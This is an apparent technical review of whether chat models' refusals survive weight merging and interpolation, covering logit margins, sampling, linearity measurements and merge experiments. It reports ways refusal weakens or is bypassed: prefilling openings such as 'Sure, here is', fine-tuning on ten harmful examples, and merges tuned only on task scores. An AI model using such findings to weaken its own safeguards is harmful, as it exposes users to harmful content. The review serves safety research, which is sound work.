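As the complying model's weight rises from zero, the refusal rate falls from 100% to 80% at 0.1, to 60% at 0.25, to 40% at 0.375, to 20% at 0.5 and to zero at 0.75. With hundreds of prompts, these steps would look like a continuous decline. But if all five margins at the complying endpoint were −5, they would all cross zero at 0.375, and the refusal rate would drop there from 100% to 0%.

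How suddenly safe behaviour declines therefore doesn't prove whether the network is linear. A sudden drop may only mean that the prompts are alike, and a varied set of prompts can make the decline gradual even if the network is nonlinear.

Real test sets do seem to be varied. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four chat models and sampled 20 replies per prompt from each, using four levels of randomness and five random seeds. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies received the same label (refuse, partly comply or comply). 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Stability is only an indirect sign of the margin, but these results suggest that a test set of copyright requests and one of self-harm requests could give very different curves for the same pair of models.

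Some patterns would count against exact linearity. If the logits are affine and both endpoints use the same token to refuse, that token's lead over each rival changes linearly between them. A prompt can then switch from refusal to compliance at most once between a refusing endpoint and a complying one. If both endpoints rank the refusing token first, every model interpolated between them must too, so compliance anywhere between them would show that the logits are not affine. If the endpoints refuse with different tokens, compliance between them would not count against linearity, as the "I" and "Sorry" example shows. The most direct test is to record the logits and check whether the difference between two of them follows a straight line.

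### Sampling

Chatbots usually sample their tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one, so a positive margin makes refusal probable but not certain. If the only possible tokens are one that refuses and one that complies, the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−m)) for a margin of m. A margin of 3 gives about 95%. Over ten independent samples, the chance that at least one complies is 38%.

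The same-word guarantee has a counterpart for sampling. Liu and colleagues prove that averaging two models' logits is the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of their probabilities for each token and then rescaling the results to add up to one. A geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding ordinary average, so the results add up to at most one before rescaling, and rescaling cannot lower them. The interpolant therefore gives each token at least the weighted geometric mean of the endpoints' probabilities. If both endpoints give "I" a probability of at least 95%, so does the interpolant. The same bound applies at each later token, so the interpolant is at least as likely to produce any particular refusal in full as the endpoint less likely to produce it.

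That protects each wording separately, but not refusal as a whole. In the "I" and "Sorry" table, each endpoint opens with a refusing token about 73% of the time, but the midpoint does so only 31%.

Sampling also smooths the refusal curve. For the prompt with margins of 3 and −5, the probability of refusal falls gradually from 95% to under 1% along the segment, passing 50% at w = 3/8. With margins of 30 and −50, it still passes 50% at w = 3/8, but falls from 95% to 5% within about 7% of the segment. The larger margins alone make the drop steeper, without any curvature in the network.

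Developers control the randomness through the temperature, which divides every logit before the software computes probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns a margin of 3 into 1.5 and reduces the chance of refusal from 95% to 82%. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in seven chat models. On prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% of samples were still refusals at temperature 2. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. A merge that shrinks the margin without reversing it could therefore pass a greedy test and still make harmful replies more common in use.

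Even with greedy decoding (temperature zero), Larsen saw the label change between seeds on 5% to 12% of prompts, probably because of rounding differences on the graphics processors and inconsistency in the model that labelled the replies. Rounding would most affect prompts with margins close to zero.

### Long replies and the first few tokens

A reply may run to hundreds of tokens, each with its own logits, but refusal in ordinary chat models depends mostly on the first few, so a guarantee about the opening could still be useful. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the pre-trained models behind them, token by token, on harmful answers to harmful requests. The two sets of probabilities differed far more at the first few tokens than later, so refusal training had mainly changed how replies begin.

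They also found that the beginning of a reply strongly affects the rest. The pre-trained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test instructions, but only 2.1% when they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat version answered harmfully 42.1% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied the first 40.

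If the endpoints agree on an opening that refuses, an affine merge has probably kept most of what makes them refuse. But if they share a weakness, such as complying after "Sure, here is", and continue in the same words, the merged model will do the same. Consistent with this, *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that merged models that refuse plain harmful requests can still comply under attack, often because of a weakness in the model they started from.

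An experiment with blended outputs also suggests that the opening of a response matters. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) mixed a safe model's next-token probabilities into those of Llama-3.1-8B, a pre-trained model without safety training. The method also searches over several possible openings, and without any further mixed steps it produced refusals on 30.4% of a set of harmful requests. Mixing for three steps raised this to 92.7%. After six mixed steps, a mathematics model would begin with a refusal but then give the harmful answer anyway, so the researchers extended the mixing to 20 steps.

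A reply that mixes refusal and help doesn't rule this out. In the fake credit card example, when Liu and colleagues gave the preference-tuned version a coefficient of 1/6, the reply disavowed criminal activity and then gave a general overview of the method. Margins that vary along the reply could produce this pattern. Suppose the endpoints' margins are 3 and −1 at the opening, but 1 and −3 at the point after the refusal where the reply could stop or go on to help. The midpoint's margins are then 1 and −1, so it refuses and then helps. A test of only the opening would count this reply as safe.

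Some refusal training methods affect more of a reply than others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference tuning with a staged version by measuring how strongly each suppresses individual tokens of an unsafe reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 3.3 under the standard method and 9.0 under the staged one. Endpoints trained with the staged method would have more margin to lose after the opening of a reply.

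The margin between "I" and "Sure" at the first token is a poor guide to whether a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, will refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that two such models began most replies to harmful requests with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refused. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four other reasoning models and could predict refusal from the network's internal state at the first token of the reasoning, but hardly at all from which token it was.

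The opening of a response still has some influence. When Yang and colleagues forced one of their models to start with the token "Safety", its attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 4.5%. But the same-word guarantee covers the final answer only if the endpoints write identical reasoning first. Two separately fine-tuned models are unlikely to do that over hundreds of tokens, so even if the logits were affine, we could conclude little about whether the averaged model refuses.

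## Measurements of how nearly affine fine-tuned networks are

When copies of one well-trained network are fine-tuned separately, averaging their weights often gives roughly the average of their internal features and outputs. The match would be exact if the network were an affine function of its weights. But almost all the evidence comes from ordinary images and text, and an error too small to affect accuracy there could still be larger than the margin by which a model favours refusing over complying.

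### Cross-task linearity

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, made the most direct measurements. They compared features, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. Let f⁽ˡ⁾(θ) stand for the features at layer l of the model with weights θ. Two fine-tuned models satisfy cross-task linearity if

f⁽ˡ⁾((1 − α)θA + αθB) ≈ (1 − α)f⁽ˡ⁾(θA) + αf⁽ˡ⁾(θB)

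at every layer and for every α from 0 to 1. The last layer's features are the model's outputs, so the definition covers logits too. The two models may come from different fine-tuning tasks, hence "cross-task".

For each test input, Zhou and colleagues compared the interpolant's features with the weighted average of the endpoints' features in two ways. They measured the cosine similarity between the two, using the cosine similarity between the endpoints' features as a baseline because endpoints with nearly identical features would pass the test trivially. They also compared lengths by projecting the interpolant's features onto the averaged features and dividing the projection's length by that of the averaged features, so a perfect match gives 1.

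The first measurements used small image classifiers. One set learned upright handwritten digits and then digits rotated by 22.5 to 90 degrees. Another set learned five classes of photograph, and separate copies then learned other groups of five. With α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the cosine similarity was consistently close to 1, even where the endpoints' features clearly differed, and the length ratios clustered around 1.

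Larger models gave similar results. Zhou and colleagues used vision transformers fine-tuned on eight image tasks and T5 models fine-tuned on six language tasks, such as classifying film reviews and summarising news. They added two scaled task vectors to the pre-trained model and compared the resulting model's features with the average of the features from two other models, each with one of the vectors added at twice the strength. In T5's decoder, the part that writes the output, they compared features at the step where it generates its first token. Refusal in ordinary chat models depends heavily on that step, so this is the most relevant of their measurements, although none of the six tasks involved refusal.

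They also compared weight averages with ensembles, which average the models' logits, for all 1,140 groups of three from 20 vision transformers fine-tuned on the same image collection. Across the groups, the accuracy of the weight-averaged model rose with the accuracy of the ensemble.

Of the possible causes tested, pre-training mattered most. The match improved with more pre-training and with fine-tuning data that resembled the pre-training data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. Harmful requests paired with refusals don't look much like typical pre-training text, so the match may be weaker for refusal training, but this is a guess because the experiments used small image classifiers.

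Zhou and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the interpolation gap of a smooth output:

|gap| ≤ ½α(1 − α)λ‖θA − θB‖² + a remainder of cubic order,

where λ is the largest curvature at a reference point. This is the earlier gap formula with the worst-case curvature in place of the curvature along the line. It is only a partial proof of cross-task linearity, because it doesn't show that fine-tuned networks have low curvature or lie close together. To check it, they fine-tuned small image classifiers with different settings and took the loss as the output. Curvature times squared distance explained about 90% of the variation in the gap, against 84% for squared distance alone and 78% for curvature alone. This is good support for the formula, but only for a loss averaged over many images. The extension to three or more models rests on a conjecture that the property passes from pair to pair,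 and they left a full study of large language models to future work.

Even a very close match in features doesn't guarantee refusal. Suppose the last layer has two features and the second is the refusal margin. If the endpoints' features average (40, 3) but the interpolant's are (40, −1), the cosine similarity is 0.995 and the length ratio is 0.993. Both are close to 1, but the margin has fallen from 3 to −1, so the model complies. Real layers have thousands of features, so these measures can miss a harmful error even more easily. A test for refusal would have to use harmful prompts and measure the error in the direction that separates refusing tokens from complying ones.

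### Loss barriers and linear mode connectivity

Most research on the line between two models has measured the loss instead. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, define the loss barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the average of the endpoints' losses:

max L((1 − α)θA + αθB) − ½[L(θA) + L(θB)],

where α runs from 0 to 1. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, subtract the weighted average at each point before taking the maximum. The two versions agree if the endpoints have equal losses. If the losses are 1 and 3 and the loss climbs in a straight line between them, the first version gives a barrier of 1 and the second gives zero.

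Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss barrier between them is close to zero. Earlier researchers found this in networks that trained together for a short time and then separately on the same task. Models fine-tuned on different tasks are often not linearly mode connected, because each has a higher loss on the other's task. Zhou and colleagues found that averaging the weights of such models could still average their features almost exactly.

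A near-affine network should have no barrier of the second kind. If the outputs obey the identity exactly and the loss is a convex function of the outputs, as the usual training loss for language models is, then the interpolant's loss is at most the weighted average of the endpoints' losses. The reverse doesn't follow, because very different outputs can have the same average loss. A flat loss between the endpoints is therefore weaker evidence that a network is near-affine than matching features are.

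A low loss barrier is even weaker evidence that refusal survives averaging. Suppose a test set has 10,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful, and the loss on those 10 rises from 0.1 to 5 at the midpoint between the two models. The average loss rises by only 0.0049, so the loss curve would look flat. Most test sets for loss barriers contain no harmful prompts, so their results don't directly measure refusal.

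Measuring the loss on refusals wouldn't entirely solve this, because the loss also averages over tokens. Suppose a refusal is 200 tokens long, and merging reduces the probability of its first token from 95% to 5% but leaves the probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. The model would now almost always start its reply another way, perhaps by complying. The loss on the first token rises from 0.05 to 3.0, but the average over the refusal rises by only 0.015.

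### Linearised fine-tuning

A linearised model, the first-order expansion around the starting weights, satisfies the identity exactly. We could apply the identity to ordinary fine-tuned models if they stayed close to their linearised versions, but they often don't.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image tasks in the ordinary way and then inserted the resulting task vectors into the linearised models. Accuracy on the individual tasks fell significantly, so fine-tuning had made use of the network's curvature. They also added all eight task vectors at once, with these average accuracies:

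| Model | Ordinary | Linearised after fine-tuning | Linearised before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 71.4% | 57.1% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5% | 65.0% | 81.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.1% | 75.2% | 88.5% |

Linearising an ordinary merge lowered performance by 10 to 14 points. Linearising before fine-tuning gave the best merges, so exact affinity seems to help when the network is already affine during training.

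These results are compatible with cross-task linearity because the two tests involve different lines. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked along the path from the starting model to a fine-tuned one, whereas Zhou and colleagues mostly looked along the line between two fine-tuned models. Take f(a, b) = (a + b)², with a starting model at (0, 0) and endpoints at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both endpoints output 1, and so does every point on the segment between them, so the identity holds there exactly. But the output and slopes at (0, 0) are all zero, so the linearised model outputs 0 everywhere. Both endpoints have moved the same distance in the curved direction, so they don't differ along it. For the same reason, cross-task linearity is compatible with Hidekel and Raviv's finding that slopes change greatly along the direction of fine-tuning.

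Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain successful merges by a different property, weight disentanglement, in which each task vector changes the outputs only on its own task's inputs. This doesn't require an affine network. It could also protect refusal, since a code task vector would then leave the outputs on harmful prompts unchanged. In one of the CLIP models they examined, disentanglement was strong near the starting weights but broke down when the task vectors' coefficients exceeded 1. The definition also assumes that the tasks have separate inputs. A request for malicious software is both a coding prompt and a harmful one, so a code task vector would probably change the model's response to it.

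Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, study how to keep fine-tuning close to linear. They add a penalty of ½μ‖θ − θ0‖² to the training loss, which pulls the weights back towards the starting model. After training for a time t, the weights can have moved by at most

2KE(1 − e^(−μt))/μ,

where E is the starting model's error on the fine-tuning data and K limits how fast the outputs change as the weights move. This never exceeds 2KE/μ, so a stronger penalty keeps the weights in a smaller region. From this they derive a bound on the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models:

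2K²E(4K′E/μ + 1) × (t − (1 − e^(−μt))/μ),

where K′ limits how fast the slopes change.

The second bound is a limited guide to merging chat models. It keeps growing with training time, even though the distance the weights move does not. It also stays above zero when K′ is zero and the network is exactly linear, so it doesn't measure curvature precisely. The proof assumes a squared loss, whereas language models are usually trained on the log probability of the next token. The bound also covers only outputs on the fine-tuning examples, so a model fine-tuned on code could stay close to its linearised version on all of those examples and still differ from it on a harmful prompt.

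Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also ran experiments on large language models with LoRA, the low-rank method described earlier. They studied the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of how similar the slopes are for each pair of inputs. Where linearisation was a good approximation, the kernel's eigenvalues correlated strongly with how well fine-tuning worked. This suggests that the linear approximation is useful for low-rank fine-tuning, though it doesn't show that the approximation predicts the output of an averaged model. They acknowledge that fine-tuning is not always linear, citing earlier experiments on language models, and that too strong a penalty can harm performance. Ordinary fine-tuning has no explicit penalty of this kind.

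Linearised fine-tuning can also make interference between models easier to control. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit this interference during training. Adding a task vector τ to a linearised model changes its output on any input by the vector's coefficient times Jτ, where J holds the slopes of the output with respect to the weights for that input. This change doesn't depend on which other task vectors are present, so the average squared change over another task's data is a fixed quadratic function of τ. A developer can compute this function once, share it in place of the data, and penalise it during training. In principle, the other task could be a set of harmful prompts, so that training on code would leave the logits on those prompts nearly unchanged. The exact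 function needs a matrix with one row and one column per weight, which is far too large to store, so Porrello and colleagues approximate it layer by layer.

### Mixing weights compared with mixing logits

Kiss and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging in image classifiers. They trained 100 wide ResNet-20 networks from separate random starts, formed 50 pairs, and reordered the neurons of one network in each pair to match the other. Mixtures that gave the more distant network a weight of 0.1 were on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the nearer network alone. Without the reordering, the same mixture was 0.07 points less accurate. Moving the nearer network's weights the same distance in a random direction barely changed accuracy, so the gain depended on moving towards another trained network.

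Of 10,000 test images, the mixture correctly classified about 60 that the nearer network had got wrong and misclassified about 40 that the nearer network had got right, for a small net rise in accuracy. A merged chat model could similarly refuse more harmful prompts while answering some that its nearer endpoint refused. When the mixture's label differed from the nearer network's, it was the nearer network's second most likely label about 93% of the time. If chat models behave the same way, the refusals that merging is most likely to remove are those for which the nearer endpoint's second most likely opening complies with the prompt.

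Mixing weights and mixing logits gave different results. With coefficients chosen on separate images, mixing logits raised accuracy from about 95.0% to 95.8%, while mixing weights raised it to 95.2%. Kiss and colleagues also found a large angle between the changes that the two methods made to the logits, even when the more distant network had a small coefficient.

The interpolation gap vanishes at the endpoints, but it does not shrink as a share of the change in the logits. Near A, mixing logits changes a logit by α[f(θB) − f(θA)], while mixing weights changes it by about α times the slope at A along the line to B. Both changes shrink in proportion to α, and so does the difference between them. Giving a second model a small coefficient therefore makes the total change small, but does not bring it proportionally closer to the change from logit averaging.

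These networks had different starting points, and reordering neurons only partly corrects for that. The disagreement is probably smaller between fine-tuned copies of one chat model.

### Language models along the line

In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024, revised 2025), Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis tested whether the style of a language model's writing changes predictably as its weights are interpolated. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B towards each extreme of five attributes: simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. They then interpolated between the two extremes of each attribute. To avoid cross terms, they averaged the product of each adapter's two matrices rather than the matrices themselves. Each model continued 1,000 story prompts three times, and a classifier scored the results.

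All five scores rose smoothly along the line. Simplicity, formality and politeness rose roughly linearly, while sentiment and humour levelled off near one or both ends. Perplexity on ordinary text was never higher than at the worse endpoint. Extrapolation also worked between coefficients of about −1 and 2, but beyond that range perplexity rose sharply and the scores became unpredictable. In mixtures of several attributes, changing one usually had little effect on the others, with a few exceptions among humour, formality and politeness.

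This is encouraging evidence from a real language model, but it doesn't show that the logits are affine. Each score is a probability from a separate classifier, averaged over thousands of texts, and averaging over varied prompts can smooth out abrupt changes on individual prompts. The plateaus don't count against affine logits either, since a probability levels off near 0 and 1 even if its logit changes linearly.

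Refusal is less like politeness than like a switch between two ways of replying. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, studied such a switch by interpolating between two versions of Qwen3-4B. The "Instruct" version answers directly and the "Thinking" version reasons at length first, which it marks with a special token. The results, averaged over five mathematics tests, were:

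| Weight of the Thinking version | Accuracy | Replies with the thinking token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% |

Accuracy changed fairly gradually, but the thinking token went from appearing in no responses to appearing in all of them between interpolation weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The network's internal features also changed gradually. At the thinking token, their main direction of variation had a correlation of 0.974 with the interpolation weight. Smoothly changing features can therefore produce an abrupt change in behaviour, as would happen if the logits were affine and the thinking token's logit rose above the highest of the others partway through the interpolation.

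The switching point also varied with the prompt. At a weight of 0.5, the token appeared in 83% of replies to school-level problems but in 50% of those to problems from a 2024 competition. A second pair of models showed a wider spread, from 71% to 0%. If refusal behaves similarly, a safety test at a weight of 0.3 would poorly predict how the model behaves at 0.5.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models contain a switch of their own. Some of their layers hold several small networks, called experts (unrelated to the separately trained "experts" that Cohere averaged). A gate scores each expert for the current input, and in the common sparse design the layer runs only the k highest-scoring experts.

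For a fixed input, the scores are affine in the gate's weights, so averaging two gates averages their scores. Picking the highest scores can still go wrong, as it did with the "I" and "Sorry" openings. Suppose k is 1 and the scores for three experts are (5, 0, 4) at one endpoint and (0, 5, 4) at the other. At the midpoint they are (2.5, 2.5, 4), so the layer runs the third expert, which neither endpoint used on this input. Here the switch happens inside the network, where it can alter every later calculation. The layer's output jumps from the first expert's to the third's when the second endpoint's weight passes 0.2. The gap formula assumes a smooth function, so it doesn't cover such jumps.

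Tran and colleagues nevertheless found low-loss lines between mixture-of-experts models. In vision transformers and the language model GPT-2, they replaced part of a layer with a randomly initialised set of experts and trained only that part, repeating this several times. Before interpolating, they matched the experts in one model with those in the other, then matched the neurons within each pair. The loss then stayed low at 25 points along the line, whether the layer ran every expert or only the top two.

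The matching was essential, and a poor choice among the 24 possible orders of four experts could be nearly as bad as no matching. In the image classifiers, the matching algorithm removed, on average, at least 96% of the gap between the barrier on the naive line and the barrier under the best possible order.

Fine-tuned copies of one mixture-of-experts chat model already have their experts in the same order, so the experts probably don't need to be matched before averaging. The copies' gates can still drift apart during fine-tuning. When two experts have nearly equal scores for an input, that input can then switch from one expert to the other along the line between the models' weights.

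## Experiments on the line between a safer and a less safe model

Several research teams have measured safety at points along the line between a safer model and a less safe one. In one experiment, a small step away from the safer model didn't reduce safety, but in another it removed most of the safer model's advantage. Merging a fine-tuned model back towards its safer original usually worked well, and so did adding an alignment task vector to most of the specialist models tested. Extrapolating a short distance past the better-aligned model improved chat quality, while going too far ruined it, but those experiments did not measure refusal.

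### From a pre-trained model to its chat version

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved in 20 steps along the line from the weights of the pre-trained Llama-2-7B to those of Llama-2-7B-Chat. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. Near the chat model, the attack success rate stayed as low as at the chat model. This surprised them because fine-tuning removes refusal so easily that they had thought safety might drop sharply as soon as the weights moved away from the chat model's.

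Exactly affine logits would also produce this flat stretch. The refusal margins would shrink from the first step, but the attack success rate would stay at zero until the first prompt's margin reached zero. Peng and colleagues always took the most likely token, so their test couldn't detect that shrinkage.

The keyword detector is unreliable at the other end of the line, near the pre-trained model. Llama 2's chat format includes a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's request. Given requests in this format, the pre-trained model sometimes repeated the system prompt instead of answering. The detector counted this as refusal, probably because the prompt contains words like "unethical" and "illegal" that are common in refusals. This made the pre-trained model look safer than it was, and may have done the same for models close to it on the line. Peng and colleagues also ran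 the sweep without the chat format, and the chat model was again much safer than the pre-trained one. The overall direction is therefore sound, but the curve's shape near the pre-trained model is unreliable.

### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues then moved the weights of four chat models in random directions. They scaled each step to the size of the weights in each layer, so a step of 0.25 changed a layer's weights by a quarter of their norm. Around every model they found a region, which they call the "safety basin", where the attack success rate stayed low. The rate rose suddenly at the basin's edge. The basin also appeared when they used a second set of harmful prompts and when they replaced the keyword detector with a classifier. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion one.

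At a step of −0.25 in one random direction, Llama-2-7B-Chat still solved an arithmetic problem correctly but began a guide to creating computer viruses. At +0.25 it refused that request. At −0.5 and +0.5 it wrote gibberish, which the keyword detector would normally count as a successful attack. The measured attack success rate therefore overstates the harm far from the chat model, but closer to it, there was a range of steps where the model was unsafe and still fluent.

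A basin doesn't prove that the network is nonlinear, because one could exist even if the logits were exactly affine in the weights. In that case, the weights that give "I" a higher logit than one particular token on a given prompt would all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The weights that give "I" the highest logit of all would be the overlap of many such regions. This overlap could form a basin, with different tokens having higher logits than "I" on different sides.

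That overlap would also be convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Any average of two models in the region therefore stays in it, which is the same-word guarantee in geometric form. A real network's basin may not be convex, and measurements along lines through a single chat model can't show whether it is. A five-pointed star looks like a basin from its centre because every line outwards leaves it only once, but the segment between two neighbouring tips runs outside the star. Similarly, two fine-tuned models could both be in the basin while their midpoint is outside it.

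Moving a model's weights in a random direction also affects the model much less than moving them in the direction training takes. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples raised its attack success rate on all 520 AdvBench requests from 0.2% to 85.2%. Ten examples allow only a few training steps, so the weights probably moved much less than in a random step of 0.25. This fits Hidekel and Raviv's finding that slopes change greatly along the direction of fine-tuning but hardly at all in a random one. A wide basin in random directions is therefore weak evidence that a merge will be safe.

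Peng and colleagues came closer to a merging experiment when they plotted the attack success rate across the plane through three models: the chat model, a copy fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, and a copy fine-tuned on those examples plus 100 safe ones. The rate rose quickly from the chat model towards the first copy but stayed low towards the second. The models between the chat model and the second copy therefore refused, as those two did, but the second copy was fine-tuned from the chat model and its training data included safe examples.

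### A sweep from base to instruct models

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged pre-trained "base" models with their official "instruct" versions to correct the overconfidence that instruct training introduces. Since merging could also weaken safety, they ran two safety tests on merges of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, varying the proportions from base to instruct. ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech, provided a toxicity score on which higher is safer. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone cause harm, so a lower score is safer.

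| Instruct model's weight | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Hazardous knowledge changed little, but the toxicity scores fell sharply at the first step away from the instruct model. Giving Gemma's base model a weight of 0.1 in the average removed 28 of the 43 points that separate the instruct model from the base model. In Qwen, the same step removed the instruct model's entire advantage.

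This result would be surprising if the logits were exactly affine along the line between the models. Suppose that the toxicity score, like refusal, depends on which of two answers has the higher logit. With affine logits, an answer switches at a base-model weight of 0.1 only if the base model favours the wrong answer more than nine times as strongly as the instruct model favours the right one. Yet Hu and colleagues found that instruct models are usually more confident than base models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, instruction tuning raised the Gemma models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90%. If toxicity questions are similar, most of the safer answers should have stayed the same at a base-model weight of 0.1. Curvature in the logits is a natural explanation, though the instruct models could have had unusually small margins between the two answers on this test.

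Hu and colleagues used SLERP for their main results but do not specify the merging method for the safety sweep, which adds some uncertainty. If they used SLERP there too, the result is probably close to linear averaging, because a model and its fine-tuned copy usually have nearly parallel weight vectors. For example, at an angle of 10 degrees, SLERP's two coefficients at the midpoint sum to 1.004, compared with 1 for a linear average.

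#### Is the base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues call the base model a "safety floor". They argue that anyone can already download it, and that any merge of the two models is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". This is true only if safety doesn't fall below the worse endpoint's level anywhere on the segment. A nonlinear network doesn't guarantee that, as the toy model with two refusal neurons showed.

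Even if logits were exactly affine along the line between two models, a model on that line could refuse fewer prompts than either endpoint. Suppose model A has refusal margins of 1 and −3 on two harmful prompts, model B has margins of −3 and 1, and the refusing token and its closest rival stay the same throughout. Each model refuses one of the two prompts, but their midpoint has a margin of −1 on both, so it refuses neither.

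The sweep contradicts the claim. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma merges scored above both endpoints on hazardous knowledge, by at least 0.8 points, and six of the nine Qwen merges did too. These differences are small, and Hu and colleagues report no error bars for them. The nine merges also aren't independent evidence, because neighbouring merges are similar models answering the same questions. The results don't support the word "inherently", but they also don't establish that merging makes a model substantially more dangerous than its base.

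The rise in hazardous knowledge may come from the same gain in general knowledge that makes these merges attractive. On MMLU-Pro, a hard general knowledge test, the Qwen merge with an instruct weight of 0.7 scored 45.8%, against 43.6% for the base model and 43.1% for the instruct model. Its hazardous knowledge score also peaked at 0.7. A merge that answers more biology and chemistry questions correctly will probably also answer more of the dangerous ones.

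The floor is also a poor standard for a developer. A company that deploys a merged chatbot is usually replacing an instruct model, so its users lose whatever safety the merge removes. The merge may also be more useful to an attacker than the base model. With an instruct weight of 0.9, Gemma followed 76.2% of the instructions in a standard test, compared with 77.1% for the instruct model and 19.4% for the base model, but it had lost about two thirds of the instruct model's advantage on ToxiGen. Hu and colleagues warn developers to test any merge thoroughly for safety before using it.

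### Merging a fine-tuned model back with its original

A developer who fine-tunes a chat model on harmless data, such as medical conversations, often weakens its refusals by accident. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested a simple remedy, which is to average the fine-tuned model with the original:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_original + λθ_fine-tuned.

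They fine-tuned the instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on four tasks. The original model has no adapter, so merging it with the fine-tuned model just multiplies the adapter's update by λ, without the cross terms that come from averaging two adapters. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that did best on held-out examples of the task. A classifier judged whether replies to harmful requests were harmful. The requests came from AdvBench and HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests in 11 categories.

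The original Llama-3 had attack success rates of 0% on AdvBench and 1.2% on HEx-PHI. After fine-tuning and merging, the results were:

| Task | Task score (original / fine-tuned / merged) | AdvBench attacks (fine-tuned / merged) | HEx-PHI attacks (fine-tuned / merged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3% / 67.8% / 69.2% | 4.3% / 0.6% | 12.4% / 6.4% |
| Medical advice | 0.524 / 0.571 / 0.574 | 30.1% / 0.3% | 38.9% / 4.1% |
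| Code | 71.6% / 74.2% / 75.3% | 2.3% / 0.7% | 11.7% / 4.3% |
| Tool use | 0.898 / 0.899 / 0.927 | 0.8% / 0.8% | 3.5% / 2.4% |

Merging restored most of the lost safety and improved the task scores slightly. The most striking case was the medical model, where the success rate of AdvBench attacks fell from 30.1% to 0.3%. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of limiting change during training, left that rate above 22%.

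Gemma and Qwen had less safety to recover. Merging lowered the HEx-PHI rate of Qwen's reasoning model from 17.9% to 12.3%, against 9.1% for the original. Qwen's tool-use model is another case where the merge was less safe than both endpoints, with a HEx-PHI rate of 9.4%, against 8.1% for the fine-tuned model and 9.1% for the original. The difference from the original is about one prompt in 330, so it could easily be chance.

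These results fit affine logits well. Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't directly train the model to comply with harmful requests, so it may leave only slightly negative margins on the prompts it affects. If a prompt's margin goes from 5 to −1, refusal lasts until λ reaches 5/6, so most of the fine-tuning can be kept while refusal returns. The task scores above both endpoints are also consistent with affine logits. They can arise when each endpoint is narrowly wrong where the other is clearly right, which is the reverse of the two-prompt example.

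The choice of λ seems to matter a lot. On the medical task, Farn and colleagues also merged Llama-3 with SLERP, which gave a rate of 5.8% on AdvBench and 24.3% on HEx-PHI, compared with 0.3% and 4.1% for ordinary averaging. A low-rank update leaves the weights almost parallel to the original's, so the two methods should give nearly the same model for the same λ. The results probably differ because the searches for λ settled on different values. Both searches used only medical performance, on which the two merges scored almost the same (0.579 and 0.574). A developer who tunes a merge on task scores alone could therefore lose much of the safety without noticing.

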